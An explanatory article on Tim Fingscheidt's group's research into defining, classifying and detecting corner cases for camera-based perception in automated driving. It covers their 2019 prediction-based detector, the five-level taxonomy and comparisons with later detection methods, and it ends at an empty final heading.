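# Tim Fingscheidt's work on corner cases in visual perception for automated driving

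## What is a corner case, and why did it need a definition?

In automated driving, a corner case is a rare, unexpected or difficult situation that may cause a vehicle's perception system to fail. Examples include a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer, lost cargo lying on the road, and a low sun blinding the camera. Engineers use the term loosely, and Tim Fingscheidt and his co-authors have tried to define it, classify the situations it covers, and detect them in video.

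Fingscheidt has been a professor at Technische Universität Braunschweig since 2006 and heads its department for signal processing and machine learning, according to the university's online CV, *Tim Fingscheidt*. The first paper in the series, *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019), proposed a definition of corner cases and a detector for them. Fingscheidt wrote it with Jan-Aike Bolte, Andreas Bär and Daniel Lipinski. In 2020 Jasmin Breitenstein, Jan-Aike Termöhlen, Lipinski and Fingscheidt published a taxonomy with five levels, and the same four linked those levels to detection methods in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021). *What Does Really Count?* (2023) then measured which corner cases matter to a perception model. Breitenstein and Fingscheidt wrote it with Florian Heidecker, Maria Lyssenko, Daniel Bogdoll, Maarten Bieshaar, J. Marius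 Zöllner and Bernhard Sick. Lipinski worked at Volkswagen, which supported the 2019 and 2021 papers. The German economics ministry funded the 2023 paper.

### How a perception model learns, and where it fails

A camera produces grids of coloured pixels. To turn them into information a car can use, developers train a neural network on images that people have labelled. The network makes a guess for an image, and a training algorithm compares the guess with the label and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. Bolte and colleagues ran 210,000 such steps, each on two or four images.

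Their network performed semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class. For each pixel, the network computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. The classes came from Cityscapes, a widely used benchmark of labelled street images from 50 cities. It has 19 classes for training, including road, sky, person, car and bicycle.

To grade a segmentation, researchers count pixels class by class. True positives (TP) are pixels that both the model and the true labelling give to the class. False positives (FP) carry the class only in the model's output, and false negatives (FN) only in the true labelling. The intersection over union is then

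IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels, and the model finds 800 of them but also labels 100 pixels of pavement as "person". The IoU is 800 / 1,100, or about 0.73. The main figure reported is usually the mIoU, the mean IoU over all classes. The 2019 network reached an mIoU of 78.4% on the Cityscapes evaluation images.

That figure describes performance on images much like those in the training set. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of AI safety methods, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) point out that neural networks do poorly, compared with humans, on data that differ structurally from their training data. Their examples are a carnival and a cycling race. Rare situations appear in few training images or none, so training hardly adjusts the network to them. The network also cannot abstain. Cityscapes has no class for bears, so the network must give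 every pixel of a bear on the road one of the 19 labels. Bolte and colleagues noted that networks tend to be overconfident in such classifications.

Recording more kilometres is a slow way to capture the worst events because they are so rare. *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases* (Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that a fatal accident occurs about once every 226 million kilometres on German roads.

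One response is out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding whether an input is unlike the data on which a model was trained. A typical method computes a score for the input and treats the input as foreign if the score is below a chosen threshold. Most methods come from image classification, where a network gives one label to a whole picture, and they often need parts of a classification network. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) still saw this as a limit on their use for street scenes in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. Another difficulty for driving is that an oddly painted house front may be as foreign to the training data as a bear, but a car can safely ignore the house front.

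### Two uses for a detector

Bolte and colleagues had two uses in mind for their detector. Online, it runs in the vehicle alongside the driving system, as a redundant warning function that reports how unusual the current situation is. Offline, it searches large collections of recorded video and returns as much unusual material as the user asks for. Developers can then avoid storing hours of uneventful driving and show the selected scenes to a network more often during training. Breitenstein and colleagues added in 2021 that the offline detector can also pick test data, and that automatic selection saves time and money.

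*Abteilung Signalverarbeitung und Machine Learning*, the Technische Universität Braunschweig department's report on its work in 2019, describes a continuing project of this kind with Volkswagen Group Innovation. The project aimed to find short image sequences that show critical or rare traffic events. The researchers built a software tool and worked on making it run on more than one image collection.

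The two uses need slightly different concepts of a corner case. A warning in the car is useful only if it concerns something that could affect the drive. In an archive, the useful clips are the ones a network would learn from, which may well include a quiet street under snow.

### A term without an agreed meaning

Either use requires a way to check whether the detector was right. Measuring the usual error rates, for missed cases and false alarms, requires footage in which people have marked the corner cases, and Bolte and colleagues knew of no such dataset for autonomous driving. Nobody can mark corner cases consistently without a definition, which is why Bolte and colleagues called detection an "ill-defined problem."

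The definition was no more settled two years later. On 11 May 2021, ARCADE, an EU-funded project on road automation, held an online workshop on "edge cases" with 70 to 80 participants. Kalisvaart and colleagues wrote in their summary of the discussion, "Definitions are diverse and not precise".

The workshop notes show how widely the definitions differed. *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021) quotes a 2019 specification from the standards bodies DIN and SAE. It defines a corner case as a scenario in which two or more parameter values, each within the system's capabilities, combine into a rare condition that challenges it. In an edge case, extreme values or the mere presence of a parameter cause the challenge. The safety researcher Philip Koopman also reserves "corner case" for combinations of normal conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian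 in the roadway. A draft from a United Nations working group gives an unexpected type of animal on a highway as an example of an edge case. Fingscheidt's group lists a bear in a residential street among its corner cases, although it would be an edge case under the DIN and SAE definition.

Participants also asked whether "corner", "edge" and "critical" cases were synonyms, whether an edge case always means an accident, and whether a cyberattack counts. They concluded that an edge case for one system may not be one for another, which complicates any definition. A scene that causes problems for a laser scanner may cause none for radar.

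Houben and colleagues found a similar split in their survey of the research literature. Some researchers use "corner case" for any input on which a system behaves wrongly, while others use it mainly for rare combinations of input values. The survey uses the first meaning. It also restates the 2019 definition by Bolte and colleagues as a detector's failure to detect relevant objects at relevant locations. The original definition instead required that the system cannot predict the event, and a system can detect a pedestrian without predicting their next step.

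Fingscheidt and Bär are among the survey's many authors, although others wrote its passage on corner cases. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, published the same year by Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, including Fingscheidt (2021), defines corner cases as data that occur infrequently or represent a critical situation, and that datasets contain only to a limited extent. The 2021 paper on detection methods kept the 2019 definition, so Fingscheidt co-authored papers with three different definitions within a year. The papers' different purposes help explain this, but readers have to check which definition applies.

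### Anomaly and novelty

Before defining a corner case, Bolte and colleagues distinguished between two older, related research fields. Anomaly detection looks for samples that depart from expected normal behaviour, while novelty detection looks for samples that depart from the data seen in training. People confuse the two because both start from a model trained on normal data.

The training data represent only some of the traffic situations that are normal. A novelty is any situation they don't represent, and an anomaly is one that isn't normal at all. Every anomaly is therefore a novelty, but a novelty can also be a normal situation missing from the training data. Breitenstein and colleagues' 2021 paper gives the example of a car entering a freeway when the training data covered only lane changes and turns. The manoeuvre is normal but new to the system. Every novelty is also an anomaly only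 if the training data are diverse enough to represent normality well.

The argument assumes that the training data contain nothing abnormal. If they include a recording of a crash, a similar crash later on is still an anomaly but no longer a novelty. For street video, the main practical problem is that no dataset covers everything normal that can happen on a road, so a novelty detector will flag many harmless situations.

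### The 2019 definition

Bolte and colleagues chose predictability as their starting point. If a novel, abnormal or critical event is technically predictable, they reasoned, the driving system will respond adequately and no major problem arises. Unpredictability alone is too broad, however, so they added two conditions. A corner case exists if there is

- a relevant object, or class of object,
- in a relevant location,
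- that a modern autonomous driving system cannot predict.

All three conditions must hold at once. In 2023 Breitenstein and colleagues called this definition the first of a corner case for automated driving, although the DIN and SAE specification dates from the same year.

The first condition rules out an aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image. The system may have been unable to predict it, but "in most cases" it is irrelevant to the driving task. An exception would be an aircraft making an emergency landing on a motorway, which would be highly relevant but which a list of relevant classes drawn up in advance would miss. For their own experiments, the researchers used such a list, made up of the eight mobile classes in Cityscapes (person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle).

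A pedestrian who behaves erratically a long way off meets the first and third conditions but not the one on location, being too far from the vehicle or its future path. The same behaviour can become a corner case a few seconds later, when the car is closer. Whether something is a corner case therefore depends on the moment and on the ego vehicle, the one that carries the camera.

The third example is an event that is sudden, and perhaps critical, but predictable. Bolte and colleagues treated it as a "don't care" situation but conceded that some people might still view it as a corner case. That view is reasonable, because a system may correctly predict that a cyclist will swerve and still not have room to brake. The group's later taxonomy includes "risky scenarios", such as overtaking a cyclist, which resemble situations in the training data but are still potentially dangerous.

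A pedestrian who suddenly crosses the street in a bend, close to the car, meets all three conditions. This happens in one of the videos the researchers used to test their detector.

The definition does not require a corner case to be rare, so an unpredictable swerve in front of the car would qualify even if it happened every day. It also does not require the perception model to make a mistake, which is the only criterion for Houben and colleagues. Because the definition requires an object, it excludes overexposure, dead pixels and a snow-covered city. Breitenstein and colleagues listed all of these as corner cases in 2021, in the same paper in which they said they followed the 2019 definition. Their taxonomy is inconsistent with that definition as written, because it includes whatever degrades the image as well as dangerous surprises in traffic.

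The definition doesn't specify how near an object must be or which system's predictions count. Schmidt and colleagues called it ambiguous because it depends both on which objects are present and on where they are. They proposed a definition based on the training data instead, in which a new sample is a corner case if the sample and its correct label together have a probability close to zero under the training distribution. Fog then stops being a corner case once the training set contains enough of it. This definition doesn't require a judgement about relevance, but that judgement excluded harmless oddities, and a driver-warning system would need to restore it in some form. Bolte and colleagues kept relevance and approximated it with crude numerical values based on a pixel's class and its height in the image, so that a detector could compute a score.

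## How does the 2019 detector score a video frame?

Bolte and colleagues' detector has a module for each part of their definition. One network finds the relevant objects in a frame, and another predicts the current frame from earlier ones. A final stage compares the prediction with the real frame and combines the result with the locations of the relevant objects to give the frame a corner case score from 0 to 1.

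### From pixels to a score

In the paper's notation, m_t(i) is the class that the segmentation network gives to pixel i of frame t.

The prediction network receives several earlier frames and computes an image of the current one. It needs no human labels for training, because its prediction can be compared with the real frame. Subtracting the real frame from the prediction gives an error e_t(i) for every pixel. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. If the network predicts 120 for a pixel and the camera records 100, the error is 20.

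Much of this error has nothing to do with traffic, since trees and house fronts are also hard to predict from a moving car. The detector therefore keeps the error only where the segmentation network has found one of the eight mobile classes. This is equation 5 of the paper:

e_t,rel(i) = e_t(i) if m_t(i) is in S_rel, and 0 otherwise

S_rel is the set of these eight classes. Equation 6 squares the remaining errors, weights them by their height in the image and adds them up:

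ε′_t = Σ e_t,rel(i)² × (1 − h_i / (H − 1))

The sum Σ runs over all pixels. H is the height of the image in pixels, and h_i is the row of pixel i, counting from 0 at the bottom to H − 1 at the top. The factor in brackets is therefore 1 in the bottom row and 0 in the top row. It stands in for distance, because on a flat road the ground near the car appears low in the image.

The raw score ε′_t has no fixed upper limit that would be useful in practice. Equation 7 rescales it:

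ε_t = (ε′_t − min ε′_τ) / (max ε′_τ − min ε′_τ)

Here ε_t is the corner case score. The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest raw scores among the frames τ in a comparison set T. When the detector searches an archive, T may contain all the footage under analysis. In the car, T may contain every frame up to the present or a fixed set of validation footage.

The last step compares the score with a threshold between 0 and 1. For use in the car, developers would tune the threshold on validation data to balance missed cases against false alarms. When searching an archive, the user can raise the threshold to get less footage or lower it to get more. The detector can also show where in the frame the problem is by adding up the errors separately for small squares, for example 32 by 32 pixels.

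An invented example shows the effect of the height weighting. Suppose the image is 256 pixels high, and the prediction is off by 20 brightness levels on 100 pixels of a cyclist, all in the same row for simplicity. Each pixel then has a squared error of 400. If the pixels are in row 51 from the bottom, the weight is 1 − 51/255 = 0.8, and the raw score is 100 × 400 × 0.8 = 32,000. In row 204, the weight is 0.2 and the raw score is 8,000. If the raw scores in the comparison set range from 0 to 40,000, the final scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.5 the detector would report the cyclist only in the lower position.

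### The 2019 experiments

Segmentation was the more mature half of the system, and the network's mIoU of 78.4% was close to the best results of the time. Prediction was harder, because researchers had tested most earlier methods on video from fixed cameras. When the camera is in a moving car, almost everything in the picture shifts between frames.

Bolte and colleagues compared two prediction networks, each with about seven million adjustable parameters. PredNet was an existing network that could capture some of the motion in driving video. The other was an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then expands it into an image. Training an autoencoder only to reduce squared error tends to produce blurry images, so they added a network that learned to distinguish real image patches from predicted ones, and trained the autoencoder to make that distinction harder.

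The researchers trained and tested the networks on the three demonstration videos that come with Cityscapes, shrunk to 512 by 256 pixels and converted to greyscale. They trained each network on two of the videos and had it predict the third. They repeated this for all three combinations and averaged the results.

The mean squared error was 319.19 for PredNet and 209.78 for the autoencoder, or typical errors of about 18 and 14 brightness levels. PredNet scored higher on the structural similarity index (SSIM), with 0.795 against 0.721. SSIM measures how well the visible structures of two images match and equals 1 for identical images. The researchers chose the autoencoder because it was easier to modify and because the corner case score is based on squared error. It is unclear whether PredNet's images, with their higher SSIM, would have been better for finding badly predicted people and cars.

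The squared error was much higher in finely detailed parts of the picture, where a slightly misplaced edge can produce a large error even though nothing unusual has happened. The researchers therefore applied a 10-by-10-pixel blur to both the real and the predicted images before subtracting them. The error then stayed near zero in many ordinary situations and rose in fewer, clearer peaks. Blurring probably also hides some small, distant objects, but the height weighting gives those less weight anyway.

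The paper shows the complete detector's results on one of the three videos and marks three situations with medium to high scores. In one, the car ahead turns right while the ego vehicle moves slightly left to pass it. In another, an oncoming car is close to the ego vehicle. In the third, which has the highest score, a woman suddenly crosses the road in a bend.

The pedestrian is a convincing corner case, but the other two situations are everyday traffic. The definition refers to what a modern driving system cannot predict, but the detector measured what a small network could not predict after training on two videos, which includes a lot of normal driving. A network trained on thousands of oncoming cars would presumably predict the next one better.

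Bolte and colleagues had no labelled corner cases, so they could not measure how often the detector was right. They also chose their examples from high-scoring frames, so dangerous moments that scored low would not appear among them. They described the experiments as preliminary and qualitative, and planned to stage, film and label corner cases. Two years later, Breitenstein and colleagues called the results of this kind of prediction "rewarding", but still saw a need for adequate metrics for corner cases that develop over time.

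The paper gives no processing speed either. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) therefore listed the detector as offline. Its segmentation result came from running several copies of the network on the image at three sizes, which would be a considerable load for a car's computer.

### How the score can mislead

The mask in equation 5 can exclude an object that the detector should find. A bear's error counts if the segmentation network labels the bear "person", but becomes zero if the label is "vegetation" or "terrain", however erratically the bear moves. A fallen tree adds nothing to the score even when it is labeled correctly, because vegetation is not one of the eight relevant classes.

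Bolte and colleagues expected a future version to find unknown objects with an anomaly detector for single frames. Schmidt and colleagues have since presented a method that recognises corner cases in individual images, with strong results on standard benchmarks. To improve the 2019 detector, the output of such a method would have to count towards the score without passing through the eight-class mask.

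Height in the image is also a poor measure of distance for anything tall. If a pedestrian stands directly in front of the car, their head may be near the top of the picture, where errors hardly count. The weight in Equation 6 also doesn't depend on whether an object is to the left or right. A person on the pavement gets the same weight as a person in the lane if both are in the same rows, although Bolte and colleagues had tied relevance to the car's future path. They adopted the height rule to keep the paper simple. They wrote that a real system would typically use lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, to assign a depth to each pixel. It could then use those depths to estimate the time to a collision.

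Equation 6 adds up pixel errors, so large objects tend to score higher. In the invented example, a lorry with 1,000 pixels in row 51 would match the cyclist's raw score of 32,000 with a squared error of only 40 per pixel, which means its predicted brightness would be off by about 6 levels instead of 20. This effect is partly useful because nearby objects look larger, but a bus is not more of a corner case than a child at the same distance. The score also depends on contrast. A pedestrian in dark clothes on dark asphalt may change the brightness of the image very little, and so produce a small error even when their movement is completely unexpected.

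The 2019 paper offers no remedy for the effect of size. In 2021 Breitenstein and colleagues suggested prioritizing pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at the edge of the visual field, so that a detector could react when only a few pixels of a person are visible. The detector would also need to know which parts of the scene had been hidden or out of view in the previous frame.

Rescaling causes a different problem because it makes each frame's score depend on the other frames in the comparison set. If the raw scores vary, the highest-scoring frame gets 1 and the lowest gets 0, even if every frame shows uneventful driving. Adding one frame with a raw score of 160,000 to the example would reduce the cyclist's score from 0.8 to 0.2, although nothing about the cyclist had changed.

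The choice of comparison set hardly matters for sorting an archive, because rescaling preserves the order of the frames, but it matters a lot for a warning in the car. If the set contains only the drive so far, every new highest raw score becomes a 1, so the first mildly surprising car after a quiet street could set off an alarm. A fixed set of validation footage avoids this problem, but a frame with a higher raw score than any in that set would score above 1, outside the intended scale.

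### Similar methods on labelled driving video

Other researchers have tested related methods on driving videos in which people had marked the accidents. The 2019 definition covers more than accidents, but these tests give an idea of how well frame prediction works from a moving car. They usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with 50% being no better than guessing.

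In *Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection in First-Person Videos* (2019), Yao, Xu and colleagues collected 1,500 dashcam videos of accidents. A leading frame-prediction method from video surveillance achieved an AUC of only 46.1% on them. Predicting the future positions of road users instead of the whole frame raised this to 60.1%. They argued that whole frames are extremely hard to predict when the camera moves rapidly, and that a detector does not need to predict houses and billboards. The mask in Bolte and colleagues' detector excludes houses and billboards, but it does not make the remaining pixels easier to predict.

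*When, Where, and What?* by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020) offers a closer comparison. They assembled DoTA, a larger collection of 4,677 accident videos, and tested the same type of frame prediction with and without a mask that leaves only foreground objects such as people and vehicles. In *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Anomalous Scenarios in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues (2024) point out that the masked version is similar to Bolte and colleagues' approach. Unlike that approach, the masked version applies the mask before the prediction and has no height weighting.

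With the mask, the AUC fell slightly, from 67.5% to 64.8%. A second measure, which counts a detection only to the extent that the error lies on the objects involved in the accident, rose from 24.4% to 42.1%. Masking thus helped to locate accidents within the frame but didn't help to detect when they happened, which is the main thing someone searching an archive for clips needs to know.

Methods that track motion have done better. In *A Memory-Augmented Multi-Task Collaborative Framework for Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection* (2023), Liang, Li and colleagues reached 76.6% on DoTA by combining objects' predicted positions with optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel between frames. They attributed the weakness of appearance-based methods to rapid camera movement and changing light, which change the picture even when there is no accident.

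Bogdoll and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024 when they adapted *HF²-VAD*, a surveillance method, to driving. The method combines frame prediction with a reconstruction of the optical flow. *A Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection Framework via Memory-Augmented Flow Reconstruction* (2021) reports 91.1% for it on CUHK Avenue, a set of surveillance videos. Bogdoll and colleagues used simulated scenes in which the car ahead suddenly brakes. Optical flow alone gave an AUC of 79.1%, against 69.2% for frame prediction alone. The surveillance version gave frame prediction ten times the weight of optical flow, but the driving version worked better when optical flow had more weight.

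Two failures of the adapted method match weaknesses of the 2019 design. It often gave high scores to a car ahead that was merely turning, a situation much like the first one Bolte and colleagues marked in their video. Bogdoll and colleagues suspected that the training footage contained too few such turns. In heavy rain, the object detector sometimes missed a vehicle. Since the method sets the score to zero outside detected objects, it could not register anything that vehicle did.

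## What are the levels of the taxonomy, and how can each be detected?

The 2020 taxonomy also covers problems that the 2019 detector cannot reliably detect, such as a mattress in the lane or a camera blinded by the sun. According to its abstract on the literature database SciSpace, the 2020 paper organizes categories by how hard they are to detect and discusses which metrics and datasets suit each one. The group's 2021 paper restates the levels and adds three or four short scenes for each type, written almost like stage directions so that a team could film them.

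### Nine types on five levels

The table follows the 2021 restatement and starts with the level that should be easiest to detect.

| Level | Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Global outlier | A disturbance of all or much of the image | The car turns west at sunset and the sun blinds the camera |
| Pixel | Local outlier | A disturbance of a small part of the image | A leaf lands on the windscreen |
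| Domain | Domain shift | A large, constant change in appearance or place | A car from continental Europe arrives in Britain, where everyone drives on the left |
| Object | Single-point anomaly | A kind of object that was not in the training data | A person with a wheeled walking frame and another on crutches cross at a traffic light |
| Scene | Contextual anomaly | A known object in an unusual place | A tree lies across the street after a storm |
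| Scene | Collective anomaly | Known objects in unusual numbers | A demonstration fills a city street |
| Scenario | Risky | A familiar pattern that could still end in a collision | The car overtakes a cyclist on a street with no cycle lane |
| Scenario | Novel | An unfamiliar pattern that does not raise the risk of collision | The car approaches a railway crossing with open gates |
| Scenario | Anomalous | An unfamiliar pattern with a high risk of collision | A car in the next lane cuts in without signalling |

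The three scenario types differ in whether the training data contained the pattern and whether the pattern threatens a collision. A risky scenario is familiar from training but dangerous. A novel scenario is unfamiliar but harmless, and an anomalous scenario is both unfamiliar and dangerous. Patterns that are familiar and harmless are ordinary driving, so the taxonomy has no category for them.

How a scenario is classified depends on the training set. Once developers have added enough recordings of cars cutting in, that manoeuvre counts as risky instead of anomalous, though it is just as dangerous. It can also be hard to judge whether a scenario carries a risk of collision. Breitenstein and colleagues list joining a motorway as a novel scenario, although merging into fast traffic is obviously risky. The meaning of "anomaly" has also changed since 2019, when it referred to something abnormal,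 whether or not it was dangerous.

The order of the levels reflects what the 2021 paper calls the "theoretical complexity" of detection. The paper contains no experiments, so the order is a judgement, but it has some logic. A detector can recognise overexposure from a single image. To recognise that a tree is in the wrong place, it needs some idea of where trees belong. A scenario may look normal in every frame and become strange only over several. Some types still seem out of order. Breitenstein and colleagues suggest finding a demonstration by counting the people in the image, which sounds easier than finding an object for which the network has no label, although such objects are one level lower.

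### Where the taxonomy departs from the definition

Sensor faults and snow don't fit the 2019 definition because they involve no relevant object, and some scenarios fit it poorly too. Anomalous scenarios fit well, but novel scenarios are harmless, so their relevance to safety is unclear. Risky scenarios resemble the training data, so a system may well predict them, and Bolte and colleagues had excluded predictable situations.

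On the object and scene levels, whether an anomaly causes a problem depends on the example. A car parked on the pavement is a contextual anomaly, but it stands still and may be well clear of the ego vehicle's path. Schmidt and colleagues add that a known object in an odd place causes no difficulty for a model that recognises objects equally well anywhere. One object-level example is the shadow of a pedestrian still hidden behind a wall. The shadow makes the pedestrian easier to predict, so a good system should use it as a clue.

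The taxonomy and the definition can be partly reconciled if the taxonomy is read as listing reasons why perception may fail, and the definition as describing when a failure becomes dangerous. For example, dirt on the windscreen can make perception fail by hiding an unpredictable road user. This reading does not cover harmless novelties, which belong in the taxonomy only because the detector is also used to select training data.

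### Five families of methods

Breitenstein and colleagues linked the levels to detection methods, following Lopez and colleagues, who had matched types of fault to ways of detecting them in smart manufacturing. Breitenstein's group considered only deep learning on camera images and sorted the methods of the time into five families.

Reconstruction methods typically train an autoencoder on normal images. The autoencoder should then reconstruct abnormal images poorly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. Prediction methods, such as the 2019 detector, compare a predicted frame with the real one.

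Generative methods learn to produce images that resemble the training data. In a method by Lis and colleagues, one network segments a street scene and another generates a new image from the segmentation alone. If the first network labels a bear as vegetation, the second will generate a bush, and the difference between the new image and the original reveals the bear.

Feature extraction methods reduce an image to a list of numbers that describe its content. They then either classify the list directly or measure its distance from the lists of normal images. For example, a detector can learn to place the lists of normal images inside a sphere, then flag any image whose list falls too far from the center.

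Confidence scores express the certainty of a network's output. The simplest scores need only post-processing, in which the detector compares the probability of the network's top class with a threshold. Learned scores come from training, for instance from an extra branch of the network that estimates confidence. Bayesian scores measure how much the output varies between versions of the network. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network several times, with different units switched off at random each time, while a deep ensemble compares the outputs of several separately trained networks. If the results for a pixel differ, the prediction for that pixel is uncertain.

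### What the 2021 paper recommends for each level

For global outliers, Breitenstein and colleagues favour feature extraction, because the fault affects most of the image and the detector only has to give a yes-or-no result. They would like one detector to handle both overexposure and underexposure, since the two can appear in the same image at the end of a tunnel.

Fingscheidt and his coauthors recommend prediction for detecting local outliers, such as dead pixels. As the car moves, the scene moves across the image, but a dead pixel stays in the same place. A detector can use optical flow to predict where each patch should appear next and flag a patch that has not moved.

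Detecting a domain shift requires a measure of how much the new images differ from the training images. Researchers who adapt networks to new domains already use such measures, because their training tries to reduce the difference. A corner case detector can use the same measures without adapting the network. In their summary table, Breitenstein and colleagues recommend generative methods for detecting domain shifts. One example in the table, by Löhdefink, Fingscheidt and colleagues, uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. Breitenstein and colleagues want researchers to test any such measure on several new domains, since a measure that works for snow may not work for the countryside.

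On the object level, the goal is to segment the image so that the pixels of an unknown object are either labeled "unknown" or given a high uncertainty. The recommended methods are all three kinds of confidence score and generative methods. Reconstruction tended to give less meaningful results. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles were suggested as "a first step".

Breitenstein and colleagues suggest using Bayesian scores to detect contextual anomalies, because a network may be uncertain about an object in an unusual setting. They also propose giving the detector prior knowledge about the classes, which could help it detect one that is out of place. For collective anomalies, they suggest instance segmentation, which separates individual objects of the same class so that a program can count them. Someone must then set a threshold for how many are too many. A single threshold is unlikely to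 work everywhere, because forty pedestrians would be normal outside a railway station but unusual on a country road.

Prediction is the main recommendation for all three scenario types because it uses the order of events. The summary table also lists post-processed confidence scores as a recommended method for scenarios, but the text gives a reason only for prediction.

### Should a detector see corner cases in training?

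Most of these recommendations rest on the argument that no dataset contains every type of corner case and that the possible examples are endless. A detector trained on bears and lost cargo may learn to find only those and overlook a sofa. Breitenstein and colleagues call training on such examples "self-defeating" for unknown objects. They prefer detectors that learn what normal driving looks like and flag departures from it. They make the same point about domains, where a detector trained with examples of one new domain may do worse on the next, and about scenarios, many of which are also too dangerous to record.

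Pixel faults are the exception. Overexposure varies little from one street to another, so a detector trained on examples of it should encounter few unfamiliar cases. Labelled driving images with overexposure were scarce, so the paper suggests methods that can learn from a few examples. Dead pixels are easier to handle because developers can simulate them in ordinary images and train the segmentation network to recognize them as another class, which also shows where they are.

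Later results for unknown objects are evidence against a strict version of the argument. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, compared methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% if a method ranks every pixel of an unknown object above every ordinary pixel. On one of their benchmarks, which has 327 images with 31 kinds of road obstacle, Monte Carlo dropout scored 4.9%, deep ensembles 1.1% and the repainting method by Lis and colleagues 37.7%. The six best methods scored between 92% and 95.1%. All six used outlier exposure, which means training with stand-ins for unknown objects, often cut out of general photo collections and pasted into street scenes.

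The comparison includes the leading method, RbA, both with and without such stand-ins. Without them it still scored 87.9%, so most of its lead over the older methods has other causes. The stand-ins made a larger difference to false alarms. With the threshold set to find 95% of obstacle pixels, RbA wrongly flagged about 3.3% of ordinary pixels without stand-ins and about 0.08% with them.

Results on the second benchmark fit the 2021 argument better. Its images resemble Cityscapes more closely, and the highest-ranked method, PixOOD, reached 85.1% without any outliers in training. Shoeb and colleagues also share the concern about detectors that learn only the examples they have seen. One benchmark has 31 kinds of obstacle and the other has seven, so the tests cover a small part of what might lie on a road.

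In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint them into ordinary driving images. They used another model to check that each object had appeared and to correct the box around it. They then trained an object detector with one extra class for everything unknown.

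This detector found 474 of the 557 real obstacles in a test set, while the same detector trained without the painted objects found 142. False alarms rose from 144 to 471. Average precision (AP), which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, rose from 11.3% to 47.6%. For ordinary classes such as cars, AP fell slightly, from 42.2% to 40.6%.

The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because an ordinary object detector learns to treat everything outside its classes as background. A detector designed to learn normality might have done better. But Ilyas and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the labels mattered more than the number of painted objects or what they depicted. If the detector had learned to find only objects similar to the painted ones, the choice of objects should have mattered a great deal. For obstacles on the road, training with a varied set of stand-ins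 therefore now seems more promising than training on normal data alone. These experiments used single images, so they don't address the argument about scenarios.

### One score for a whole video

Even with a perfect detector for each type of corner case, it would be unclear how to report the results. Breitenstein and colleagues want a label for every pixel of an unknown object, but one label for the whole image if it is overexposed or shows a demonstration. A fallen tree needs a label for that particular object, and a scenario needs a time as well as a place. A developer choosing training clips wants to know whether a video contains any corner cases. Breitenstein and colleagues call for a general metric and suggest some kind of average, comparable to the way people measure speed, but they don't give a formula.

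Averaging a video's frame scores could easily hide the worst events. In a ten-minute video at 30 frames per second, a child who runs into the road for one second would appear in 30 of 18,000 frames. If those frames score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is about 0.0017. A video that scores 0.05 throughout because of a faint smear on the windscreen would have an average 30 times higher. Using the highest score in each video would find the child, but also every false alarm that lasts a single frame. It would also require a score of 0.8 for glare to mean the same as 0.8 for a bear, and none of the five families of methods ensures that.

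### Searching for corner cases by description

The 2021 methods are now largely historical, and developers can now also search their recordings with vision-language models. Tuelleners, Moers and colleagues (2023), engineers at the German companies fka and ZF, noted that the industry had collected perception data for decades with inconsistent labels and metadata, which makes it hard to analyse corner cases systematically. A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text, and it can search such images without labels by measuring how well each one matches a written description.

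In *VLM-C4L*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) used the vision-language model CLIP to find images with glare or fog in CODA, a collection of fewer than 10,000 real road scenes with more than 40 kinds of corner case. They chose these two conditions because a US road safety agency had linked both to crashes. In the taxonomy, glare is a global outlier and fog is a domain shift. CLIP's selection, which the researchers checked by hand, contained 1,202 images with glare and 2,509 with fog.

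The researchers then used CLIP's scores to distribute clear and borderline examples evenly across the training, validation and test sets. They added altered copies, for example with blur or different brightness, and retrained two object detectors already trained on Waymo's driving data. Training a network on new data tends to worsen its performance on the old data, so they also included 10,000 of the original Waymo images.

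The method is meant to repeat this process for further kinds of corner case, and it keeps the images that the detector finds uncertain. To measure this, it makes N altered copies of an image and counts how often the detector gives the most frequent answer:

uncertainty = 1 − (count of the most frequent answer / N)

If the detector gives the same result for five of ten copies, the uncertainty is 0.5. This is above the chosen threshold of 0.4, so the image is added to the set for future training. If eight results match, the uncertainty is 0.2 and the image is not added.

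For the Sparse R-CNN detector, AP rose from 14.6% to 32.5% in glare and from 16.7% to 30.7% in fog, but fell by 1.7 percentage points on ordinary Waymo images. Much of the improvement came from the altered copies. When Hu and colleagues split the corner case images at random and added altered copies, AP reached 29.7% in glare and 27.3% in fog, so the split based on CLIP's scores contributed about three percentage points. That figure is uncertain because the split also determines which images are in the test set. The comparison is little evidence of how well CLIP searches, since the researchers varied how they divided and altered the images but not how they found them.

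The 2021 argument for training on normal data applies to the detector that finds corner cases, so it is compatible with training a perception model on glare and fog. CLIP also helps with the shortage of labelled examples of overexposure that Breitenstein and colleagues described. But CLIP can only look for conditions that someone has already thought of, such as glare, while the object level of the taxonomy mainly covers things nobody anticipated.

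## Has the taxonomy held up in later use?

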